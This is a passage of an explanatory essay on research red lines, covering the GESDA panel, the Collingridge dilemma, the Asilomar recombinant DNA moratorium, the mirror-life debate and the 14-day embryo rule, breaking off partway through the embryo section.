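# Red lines in research on AI, quantum computing and other transformative technologies

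## What a research red line is and who can draw one

A research red line is a limit that research may not cross, whatever the expected benefit, until someone changes the limit itself. The general agreement against human cloning is an example. On 12 October 2023, the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation, hosted a panel in Geneva on who should draw such lines for newer technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing. According to Digital Watch's *Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator*, GESDA started work in September 2019 to help diplomacy keep up with science. In its invitation to the panel, GESDA assumed that scientists are best placed to foresee where their research could cross a line. It then asked whether the answer is self-regulation, in which researchers or companies set and enforce their own rules without legal compulsion.

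GESDA's *Defining the Red Line in Research* lists four takeaways from the session:

- People increasingly debate whether technologies like AI and quantum computing need more regulation to keep them accountable and transparent, and the difficulty is to set red lines without impeding progress.
- Scientists have a duty to contribute to the ethical side of their breakthroughs.
- Scientists may be best placed to say where the lines fall, but the public, funders, publishers, civil society and policymakers need to take part.
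- Countries want their lines in different places for historical, religious and cultural reasons, so rules for modern scientific collaboration must be worldwide or they will not work.

The claim about worldwide rules came from François Rivasseau, a former French ambassador who had spent fifteen years on disarmament. His claim is probably too strong. GESDA's *Proceedings of the 2023 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit* (2024) also includes stem cell biologist Robin Lovell-Badge's account of mitochondrial replacement, which gives an embryo healthy energy-producing structures from a donor's egg. Britain uses the technique, Australia has approved it, and other countries reject it. A country that objects to a procedure can keep it out of its own clinics without anyone else's consent. A ban in one country gives much less protection against a dangerous virus or a code-breaking method,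 because people elsewhere can develop it and the harm crosses borders.

### What a line forbids

A red line is easy to confuse with a moratorium or a guideline. A moratorium is an agreed or ordered halt to a kind of research, intended to be temporary. *Germline genome editing*, an article on heritable changes to human DNA, defines it as the suspension of an otherwise permitted activity for a fixed term or until some stated event, which makes a permanent moratorium a contradiction. A guideline is advice on how to do research, and researchers may depart from it.

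A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or government has said it will add safeguards or stop. At a summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union committed to identifying risk thresholds for the most advanced AI systems, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. Developers were not to cross these thresholds without effective mitigation. Work can therefore continue past a threshold if the safeguards are good enough, whereas a red line has no such exception.

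A red line can apply at five points. It can ban an experiment outright. It can leave the experiment legal but bar an agency from funding it. It can bar researchers from publishing the result, or allow the paper but withhold the data, samples or software that others would need to repeat the work. Or it can allow the research and ban a use, as the EU's AI Act does when it bans public "social scoring", the rating of citizens by their behaviour. A funding ban still lets anyone with private money do the experiment, and a publication ban applies only after the knowledge exists.

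Most writing on "AI red lines" concerns prohibited uses of AI, or behaviours that an AI system must never show even if a user asks for them. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), to which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight others contributed, gives three properties of a workable line. What it prohibits should be well defined and measurable, people should plainly find it unacceptable, and the rule should apply everywhere and at all times. The publication acknowledges that some of its own proposed lines do not fully meet these criteria. "No advising on weapons of mass destruction" is less clear than it sounds, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows.

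These tests apply reasonably well to research, except perhaps the requirement that a line hold at all times. Matthias Kaiser, a Norwegian scholar of science and the most sceptical member of the GESDA panel, pointed out that societies once forbade anatomists to dissect the dead and now allow it, while experiments on animals were once allowed and have become more restricted. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) presents such change as a strength and proposes that evidence from real incidents help refine the lines.

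A clear red line is hardest to draw in dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A study of how a bacterium survives antibiotics helps doctors choose a drug, but it could also help someone breed a strain that no drug kills. Nobody can separate the two uses by looking at the experiment alone. One old response is to let scientists decide anyway. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* uses the term "scientific libertarianism" for the view that the state and the public should give scientists wide freedom over their aims and methods. Its best-known defender is Vannevar Bush, who directed American research during the Second World War and in 1945 urged the government to lift its wartime controls.

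### Who holds which lever

**Scientists** know about the work first, and they can persuade or shame one another. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, argues that this pressure steers research far more than people notice when they equate governance with law. Sundaram interviewed members of community biology laboratories, which operate outside universities and which outsiders often imagine as lawless. Many of these laboratories require members to accept a code of ethics, and some interview applicants or require people to work in pairs. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes largely from the members, who Sundaram notes have a strong incentive to be seen behaving well.

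Scientists' weakness is their narrow training. Karl Thibault, a physicist in the GESDA audience, objected that most of them have never taken an ethics course. Pascale Fung, an AI researcher from Hong Kong, answered that they had learned, with help from ethicists and social scientists. Such help was scarce at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which had some 150 molecular biologists and one bioethicist.

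**Funders** can refuse a proposal or attach conditions to a grant before the work starts. Private money can undo these limits. Patrick Aebischer, GESDA's vice-chairman, recalled that when some American states declined to support embryo research, private institutions paid for it instead. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that a public agency's decision still carries moral weight with private funders. That may be true in a field where most people depend on public grants at some point in their careers, but it seems less likely where companies pay for the research and employ the researchers.

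**Publishers and conferences** decide what appears under their name. A few people make these decisions, and they often have to judge harm with little evidence. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* objects to relying on the intuitions of "small and unrepresentative editorial boards" and calls for open, empirical measures of harm.

**Companies** control access to the AI models they build and the computers that run them, so they can cut off a user or delay a release within hours. But caution costs them sales, which weakens their incentive to act. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites tobacco firms, which kept selling cigarettes for decades after their own research showed that smoking causes cancer, and warns that competition could push AI developers to release systems they know are risky.

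**Civil society** works through public pressure and lawsuits. In July 2026, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) announced that the group would press governments at a United Nations meeting in Geneva to prohibit AI systems and uses that threaten human rights. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression group, describes several opportunities for such campaigns: a moratorium, a win in court, or a company's decision to stop selling a product. The weakness of this approach is that somebody else makes the final decision in each case.

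**Governments** alone can bind everyone in their territory and punish those who disobey. They can classify research as secret. They can also make requests, as the US National Security Agency reportedly did in 2026 when it asked two AI companies to pause their code-breaking research. Officials can use the same powers against research they merely dislike. *The Chilling Effect* collects complaints of this kind against the administration of George W. Bush. In one, the health department set travel quotas that kept government scientists away from international AIDS conferences. In another, the drug regulator overruled its own expert panel on emergency contraception.

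### For and against stronger regulation

The argument for going beyond self-regulation starts from the uneven distribution of benefits and harms. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that innovation usually brings concrete, early benefits to particular people, while its harms are diffuse, delayed and fall on everyone. A laboratory or company that decides alone is therefore weighing its own gain against other people's risk. Insurance normally puts a price on such risks, but Sundaram notes that no insurer could pay out after a catastrophe that ended humanity. Scientists as well as companies also have a conflict of interest, and those who restrain themselves in public may be trying to head off stricter rules from outside.

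Sundaram distinguishes being "an authority" on a subject, as a scientist may be, from being "in authority" over what society does with it. Voters can remove a government that sets a bad limit, but a conference committee isn't accountable to them.

Opponents first point to the lost benefits, since suppressing a true result leaves everyone else more ignorant. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* argues that if most reviewers share a prejudice, the published literature can overwhelmingly support a conclusion that is more often false than true.

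Law is also slow. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, and cites generative AI, where many risks became apparent only after companies had put the systems into wide use. A law passed quickly may be no better if it draws its boundary badly. Legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research wrote rules that later advances easily bypassed. The boundary is especially hard to draw for AI. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) reports that Maas, who has written on the global governance of AI, has doubts about banning AI techniques because they are dual-use or do not correspond neatly to any identifiable harm.

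Finally, research forbidden in one country may move to another with laxer rules. The first country can then lose the benefits and still face the risk. Worldwide rules would prevent this if every country followed them, but even Rivasseau, who called for such rules, conceded that the rift between the West, China and Russia makes them hard to imagine.

Much of this disagreement is about how severe the harm is and how sure anyone can be of it. Even *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* accepts that restraint may be reasonable where the harm is extreme, tangible and scientifically demonstrable, as with a higher risk of pandemics or nuclear war. This test is usable for a finished result but poor for research that has barely begun, because demonstrating the harm might require doing the disputed experiment.

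### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out the standard version of this difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about or foresee them and can change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early in a technology's development, Collingridge wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

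His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the harms were obvious, the car was everywhere. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. People also acquire a stake in existing technology. GESDA's *Science Lens* warns that policy made late tends to accommodate the existing technology with minor adjustments.

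Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and undo easily, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would help. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, stress that he had other remedies, including keeping several technical options open and reducing the dogmatism of experts. Applied to research, his advice favours a moratorium with an end date over a permanent ban, because a short halt does limited damage if the fear proves unfounded. It also favours some caution about publishing, since nobody can withdraw a dangerous method once others have read it.

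Croy noted a gap in the argument, which is that being able to correct a decision costs money and someone has to judge how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, for the same reason that nobody foresaw the pollution. Croy answers that what people know about most technologies falls somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, so prediction can improve gradually, and control with it.

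Research may be a favourable case for control. Its harms are hard to foresee, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that control is unusually strong because public money pays for much of the work, authorities can impose moratoria, and researchers form small, well-connected groups. When a few experts feared that new particle colliders might set off a process that would destroy the Earth, others assessed the risk, and the colliders ran without causing harm. The article concedes that this could also be seen as luck. It is less hopeful about AI, which it groups with other technologies whose names cover so many different activities that a rule for the whole category is likely to miss its target.

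### Encryption, quantum computers and frontier AI

Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met exchange secrets. Each person has a pair of linked keys. Anyone may use the public key to scramble a message, but only the owner of the private key can unscramble it. In the widely used RSA system, the owner multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easier than recovering 53 and 61 from 3,233. For a product of about 600 digits, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes in a useful time. Someone who did find them could work out the private key, read the messages and forge the owner's digital signature. Banks, websites and software updates rely on systems of this general kind, which makes encryption a good example of a technology that is hard to change once it is widely used.

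A quantum computer works on quantum bits, or qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 instead of one or the other. Measuring them yields only one outcome, so the computer cannot simply try every answer at once. A quantum algorithm has to arrange its steps so that wrong answers tend to cancel and right ones reinforce each other. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to do this for factoring. His method would break RSA and the other public-key systems in common use if it ran on a quantum computer far larger and less error-prone than those of the early 2020s. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them when such a machine exists. The defence is post-quantum cryptography, which uses encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary computers but are designed to resist attack by quantum ones.

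A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Its developer trains it on enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. This takes so many specialised chips that few organisations can afford it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model remotely can watch for misuse and block users. If it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can copy and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. The same model may write software, explain chemistry and look for security flaws, so the dual-use problem applies to most of what it can do. Its developer also cannot tell from the weights how it will behave in every situation. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* considers whether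 developers can prove that systems of this kind will stay behind a given red line, and says that for many current ones "probably they cannot".

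## Recombinant DNA and mirror life, where biologists stopped their own work

The best-known case of scientists limiting their own research began with a way of joining DNA from different species. By 1973 biologists could cut DNA with enzymes, link pieces from two organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium. The bacterium copied the new DNA each time it divided, so researchers could make many copies of a gene to study. Drug companies later used the same method to make human insulin.

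Some biologists worried about the choice of bacterium. Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A gene added in the laboratory might therefore spread among people, animals or plants. Scientists who discussed the new experiments at a conference in 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger.

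### The 1974 letter

Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist whose laboratory had made some of the first recombinant molecules, took on the task and met with a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. One of them, David Baltimore, later said of certain experiments that "we didn't want to see them done at all", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*.

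On 26 July 1974 the journal *Science* printed their appeal. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that those bacteria did not already carry
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

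They advised caution about putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria but did not ask scientists to stop. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines. Finally, they called for an international meeting early in 1975, which gave the moratorium a date for review.

The eleven signatories acknowledged that they had few data on the hazards and were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also accepted that scientists would have to postpone, and perhaps abandon, some worthwhile experiments.

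Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first in the history of science and "universally observed". Sundaram says only that people complied as far as anyone can know, which is probably more accurate because the committee had no way to inspect laboratories.

In 1939, Leo Szilard urged fellow physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and some journals agreed to hold back papers. Issues in Science and Technology recounts that the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed the missing papers and took their absence as confirmation that fission could make a weapon. Berg's group stopped experiments rather than publication and announced it openly, so rivals had no missing papers to interpret.

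### Asilomar and the four containment levels

The international meeting ran for three days in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference grounds in California. Time's *DOOMSDAY* counted 134 scientists, slightly fewer than the usual figure of 150. A handful of lawyers and a few journalists also came, and the journalists had to hold their stories. Almost everyone else worked in the life sciences.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. They wanted the precautions to start strict and change as methods and evidence improved. To make this workable, they described four containment levels, each adding laboratory precautions to the one before.

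| Level | Main precautions | Typical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets | Copying DNA from cold-blooded animals in bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out, weakened bacteria | Copying DNA from mammals or animal viruses in bacteria |
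| High | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, bacteria that tests show cannot grow outside | Work that could produce a severe disease or ecological disruption |

The most useful idea at the meeting was to weaken the bacteria themselves. Scientists could breed strains that would die outside the laboratory. The participants expected these strains to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude and agreed to share them freely. Anyone who relied on a weakened strain first had to test that it was weak.

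These rules ended most of the moratorium. Researchers could now work with tumour viruses or genes for antibiotic resistance, with the right level of containment. They still could not work with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or grow more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. Berg and colleagues wrote that nobody should attempt these experiments "at this time" with the bacteria and facilities then available, so this limit was also a moratorium rather than a red line.

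For example, a researcher might have wanted to copy random fragments of human DNA in *E. coli*, hoping that one contained a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Under the 1974 letter, the researcher could proceed, but with care. Under the Asilomar rules, the same work needed moderate containment and weakened bacteria, because an unexamined piece of mammalian DNA might contain a dormant virus. Once the researcher had fully examined a fragment and found it harmless, it could go into ordinary laboratory bacteria at moderate containment, and the level could drop to low as safer bacteria became available.

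The rules eased much further than that. NIH issued its first guidelines in June 1976, based largely on the Asilomar recommendations. It began relaxing them in 1978, as researchers gained experience and the feared infections did not occur. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments of this kind in the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. The haemoglobin experiment, which had required a specially ventilated room, could be done on an ordinary bench less than ten years later.

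### Cambridge holds its own hearing

The NIH guidelines covered only researchers with NIH money, and people living near the laboratories had no part in writing them. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are located, held a special hearing on recombinant DNA on the evening NIH announced the guidelines. He argued that the debate belonged in public because everyone could be affected. In July the city council voted for a temporary moratorium of its own.

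The city then set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, and the council was prepared to ban the research completely if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. Issues in Science and Technology describes how the board met in public twice a week through the autumn of 1976. Harvard and MIT scientists explained their plans to people without scientific training, and opponents and supporters debated rival safety rules in front of the board.

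The board decided to let the research continue on stricter terms than NIH required, including a Cambridge biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The council turned the decision into an ordinance in February 1977, two years after Asilomar. Unlike a condition on a federal grant, a city law could also bind private companies. At least six other American cities and towns, including Ann Arbor and Berkeley, held similar debates, and none simply adopted the federal guidelines.

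Several months of public argument and an extra set of inspections did not drive research out of Cambridge or stop its biotechnology industry from growing. The city became such a centre of biotechnology that people nicknamed it Genetown. Issues in Science and Technology credits the trust that public participation built. That may be part of the explanation, though Harvard and MIT would have made the city an obvious place to start a biotechnology company anyway.

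### The case against Asilomar

Critics object more to how the scientists chose what to discuss than to the containment rules. The scientists left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that they had defined the issue "as a technical problem to be solved by technical means". Weiner thought this excluded the purposes of the research, its possible abuses and the long-term prospect of altering human genes. Others suspected that the scientists only wanted to prevent outside regulation.

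Defenders point out that the scientists acted before anyone had come to harm, agreed on workable rules in three days and asked a public agency to take over. Those rules became the model for the guidelines that NIH still uses, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. The narrow agenda probably helped, since a meeting that also had to settle the ethics of gene therapy might not have reached any agreement.

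This is a good defence of the containment rules, but it does not answer Weiner. Biologists knew how to keep a bacterium inside a laboratory, but they had no special knowledge of whether society should want to redesign human genes. Leaving that question out made it easier for research to continue before anyone had answered it. The Cambridge board is also evidence that ordinary citizens would not simply have banned what they did not understand.

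### The warning about mirror life

Fifty years later, biologists were arguing about mirror cells, which do not exist. Many molecules in living things can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror cell would consist entirely of molecules with the opposite handedness, some of which chemists can already make.

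In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria. The group was well placed to judge because some of its members had wanted to build them. Researchers who helped launch Build-a-Cell, a network for making synthetic cells, recall in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began work on a mirror cell around 2018. Most of the 38 said they had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk.

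Living things recognise one another partly by the shapes of their molecules. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues therefore argue that an immune system might fail to respond properly to a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might leave it alone. If it escaped, it could infect people, animals and plants and spread like an invasive species with few predators. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species.

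They also rejected containment, the solution that had worked at Asilomar. Accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories. Scientists could engineer a mirror bacterium to die outside the laboratory, but it might evolve to survive there, or somebody might deliberately remove the safeguard. John Glass, one of the 38, considers even the highest containment level too risky, according to Institut Pasteur. The group also saw little benefit in creating mirror bacteria, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell.

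They therefore recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone making a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins for a cell. They asked for no new limits on the study of individual mirror molecules and thought that most work on synthetic cells should continue.

### Funders, meetings and the United Nations

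Until recently, public funders supported research towards mirror life. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that hoped to build and safely use mirror cells, and that public funders in China and Europe supported related work. Researchers have since scaled back or abandoned these projects. Several American funders now say that they will not support attempts to create mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they pay for should avoid enabling it. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has gone less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

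Participants at scientific meetings have mostly endorsed the warning. At the 2025 Spirit of Asilomar conference, held fifty years after the original Asilomar meeting, researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". That June, nearly a hundred experts at workshops in Paris agreed that mirror organisms should not be created and that funders could help by refusing support. Scientists debated the matter again in Manchester in September, and organisers planned another meeting in Singapore for autumn 2026.

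Participants at a Washington workshop at the end of September 2025 were more divided. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists some of their individual views. One participant thought it was premature to identify measures for reducing the risk, while others wanted agreed technical milestones at which research would pause while people weighed the evidence.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has gone further than most scientific bodies by recommending a precautionary global moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland in early 2026 that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet adopted one. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) distinguishes mirror molecules, which are not its main concern, from mirror life, which could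 plausibly cause catastrophic harm. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also consider the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high, according to United Nations University.

These bodies are not entirely independent. Eleven people who co-wrote the *Science* warning advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that co-organised the Paris meeting and asked for the Washington workshop. The fund also provides the secretariat for an international group drafting policy recommendations. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists that group's four co-chairs, two of whom signed the original warning. A related concern, raised at a session described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), is that much of the recent campaign is associated with philanthropies focused on threats to human survival.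 Someone had to organise the meetings, and these links don't make the biology wrong, but they do make a long list of endorsements weaker evidence than it first appears.

### How dangerous would it be?

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the danger of mirror life has been overstated. He told BBC Science Focus, in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also believes several common antibiotics would still work, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. In his view, drug-resistant germs and diseases that jump from animals to people are likely to be worse threats.

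The evidence on whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria is mixed. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. But bacteria also have sugar chains on their surface, which immune systems use to tell their own cells from intruders. These sugars vary more in handedness than proteins do, so a mirror bacterium might be easier to detect than its proteins alone would suggest.

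Perrin's argument about drugs is weaker. Computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few existing antibiotics would be effective, and WHO expects only a small number to work. Even a good drug would protect only the people who received it, and nobody could treat wild plants and animals on a global scale. Perrin's best argument is therefore the one about immunity, which scientists can test without making anything alive. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for such experiments. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life.

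### How far upstream should the line be?

Almost everyone in the debate would accept a ban on building a dangerous mirror organism. They disagree about the research that might lead to one, because the same research could produce medicines. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly and usually reacts to them less, so a mirror drug can last longer. Two drugs containing mirror amino acids are on the market, degarelix for prostate cancer and difelikefalin for itching in dialysis patients. Dozens more candidates are in development.

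Much of the argument concerns the ribosome, the structure in every cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome would not be alive, and it could make mirror proteins for drug research much faster than chemists can. But a mirror cell would also need one, so some scientists treat it as a red line. At the Washington workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that it might be one, while the chemist Joel Schneider noted that there may be significant technical hurdles between making a mirror ribosome and making a mirror organism.

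Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China makes the fullest case against drawing a red line early. Zhu (2025) reports that his group needed nearly four years to make one large fragment of a mirror protein. The group has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years away. Nobody has even assembled a self-replicating cell from ordinary biological parts. Zhu proposes using the first such cell as a checkpoint, because governments would know more by then and still have time to act. He adds that if distant possibilities justify a moratorium on basic research, the same reasoning would justify restrictions across chemistry, physics and computer science.

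Zhu has something to lose from an early red line, because his own ribosome project would be among the first affected. His technical account is still valuable, because few people have tried this work. One of his analogies is less convincing. He says it would have been premature to ban the copying of genes long before anyone could use it to make insulin, but Berg's group did pause some of that research in 1974, and recombinant insulin reached patients in 1982.

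Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror molecules, wants a wider safety margin than Zhu's checkpoint provides. He told BBC Science Focus that a mirror cell needs both ingredients (the mirror molecules) and a recipe (a method for assembling a synthetic cell). If governments wait until somebody has the recipe, other laboratories may already have made many of the ingredients, which might leave less time than Zhu expects. Oehm argues that a line just before the final step is unsafe because crossing it even slightly would leave the world at risk.

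Fady would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but he could accept one if researchers never put it into a cell. That compromise would protect most of the medical value, but it would depend on every later owner of the technology also keeping the ribosome out of cells. The 38 scientists rejected safeguards inside the organism because of the same weakness.

### Pausing existing work and ruling out future work

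In 1974 Berg and his colleagues gave up disputed experiments that they were ready to run and wanted to do that year, and the sacrifice was obvious to everyone in the field. The flu researchers who agreed to a moratorium in 2012 also knew how to do the work they were pausing. The central prohibition on mirror life requires almost no sacrifice today, because no laboratory is known to be trying to build a mirror bacterium. Researchers have to give up current work only as the restrictions extend to earlier steps towards that goal.

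Pausing existing work also makes it easier to correct a mistake. After Asilomar, researchers could run the safer experiments first and learn from them before attempting the next, which allowed NIH to relax its rules step by step. Nobody can do this with a mirror bacterium. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and another of the 38, points out that making one to study the danger would make a hypothetical danger real. Tests on separate molecules can show whether immune cells respond to them, but not how a whole organism would behave in soil or a human gut. Limits on AI research can raise the same difficulty when they concern systems nobody has built.

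This affects how each limit could end. Berg's group asked for a meeting within months. The 2025 statement sets no date and would lift the prohibition only if research showed that mirror life posed no severe risk. Showing that could take decades, or could prove impossible without making the organism. A permanent prohibition may still be right, because mirror bacteria seem to offer little and an escape could be very harmful. But a mirror ribosome has a plausible medical use, so a limit on it would need a review date.

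A line drawn early also has to last longer. Estimates in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* put mirror microbes ten to thirty years away and their cost at about half a billion dollars. Few groups could attempt it at that price, and pressure from colleagues and funders may be enough to stop them. But the UN's scientific advisers expect progress to lower the cost and increase the number of people who might try. Some signatories of the 2025 statement have already concluded, in Think Global Health, that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and that governments need to turn it into lasting policy. Policy researchers have suggested a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention, or legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may sell.

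## Embryo research, where a legal time limit and a funding limit had different effects

Since 1990, British law has forbidden anyone to keep a human embryo growing in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. For its first 26 years, this 14-day rule stopped almost no research, because no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long. In the United States, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells in August 2001 but left privately funded research alone. The funding limit affected laboratories at once, and economists have tried to measure how much research the country lost as a result.

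### The Warnock committee

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) joins egg and sperm outside the body. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in 1978. Doctors often produce more embryos than a patient needs, and researchers wanted to study the spare ones. In 1979, a US government ethics board proposed a 14-day limit on this research. According to *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*, 14 days then seemed more than enough, since keeping an embryo alive at all was still hard.

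The British government set up its own inquiry in July 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a professor of theology, but only one working embryologist. The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) starts from the observation that people generally want some "barriers that are not to be crossed" but disagree about where to put them.

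Biology did not supply an obvious place. An embryo develops continuously, and the committee found no single stage after which research plainly had to stop. It decided to pick a date anyway, to calm public anxiety. Witnesses had suggested several:

- the start of implantation, when the embryo begins to attach to the womb at about day 6
- the end of implantation, at about day 11 to 13, which the Medical Research Council favoured
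- day 14, the choice of the British Medical Association
- day 17, when the nervous system begins to develop, which the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested
- a few days before day 22 or 23, when the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord starts to close (this came from people who thought research on an embryo was wrong only if the embryo could feel pain).

The committee chose 14 days because the primitive streak, a line of cells that sets the body's head-to-tail direction, appears on about the fifteenth day. This is the last stage at which one embryo can become identical twins, so the committee treated it as the beginning of individual development. Three members opposed all research on embryos and four others objected to creating embryos for research, which left a majority of nine to seven for allowing both.

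Parliament wrote the limit into the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. No licence can allow anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The Act as first passed treated the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days from the mixing of egg and sperm, not counting time in the freezer. Keeping an embryo for longer is a crime. A US expert panel supported the same limit in 1994, and BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14 day embryo research limit extension* lists Japan, China and the Netherlands among the many countries that follow it.

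### A rule anyone can check

Warnock defended the number on practical grounds, saying that "everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026). *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*, a legal commentary from the fertility charity Progress Educational Trust, compares the rule to a brick wall, because a client who asks whether an embryo can stay in culture past day 14 can simply be told no. Applying the containment levels from Asilomar required someone to judge how risky each experiment was, whereas an inspector can check the 14-day rule by comparing two dates in a laboratory's records. A limit based on pain would have been much harder to enforce, since nobody knew when an embryo's nervous system starts to work.

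Counting is only useful if somebody has the right to inspect the records. The Warnock Committee's most urgent recommendation was a licensing authority, independent of government and research institutions, with a chair from outside science and medicine. Researchers would have to tell the authority how many embryos they needed, how long they would keep them and why no other material would do, and its inspectors would check. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) now does this job. Paul Berg's group had no such power in 1974, so it had to trust other biologists to observe the moratorium.

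The limit was also easy to obey, because before 2016 embryos survived in the laboratory for five or six days at most. HFEA's *The regulation of scientific developments part 2* (2022), a discussion paper, describes the original limit as "in one sense theoretical". Twenty-five years of compliance is therefore weak evidence that scientists will respect a countable limit when it stops work they want to do. The rule may still have been valuable in those years if it persuaded the public to accept embryo research.

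### Is 14 days arbitrary?

Critics call the limit arbitrary because an embryo on day 15 is hardly different from the same embryo on day 14. Warnock accepted that the committee could have chosen another number but denied that "we drew it out of a hat", since the primitive streak gave a reason for stopping at about that time.

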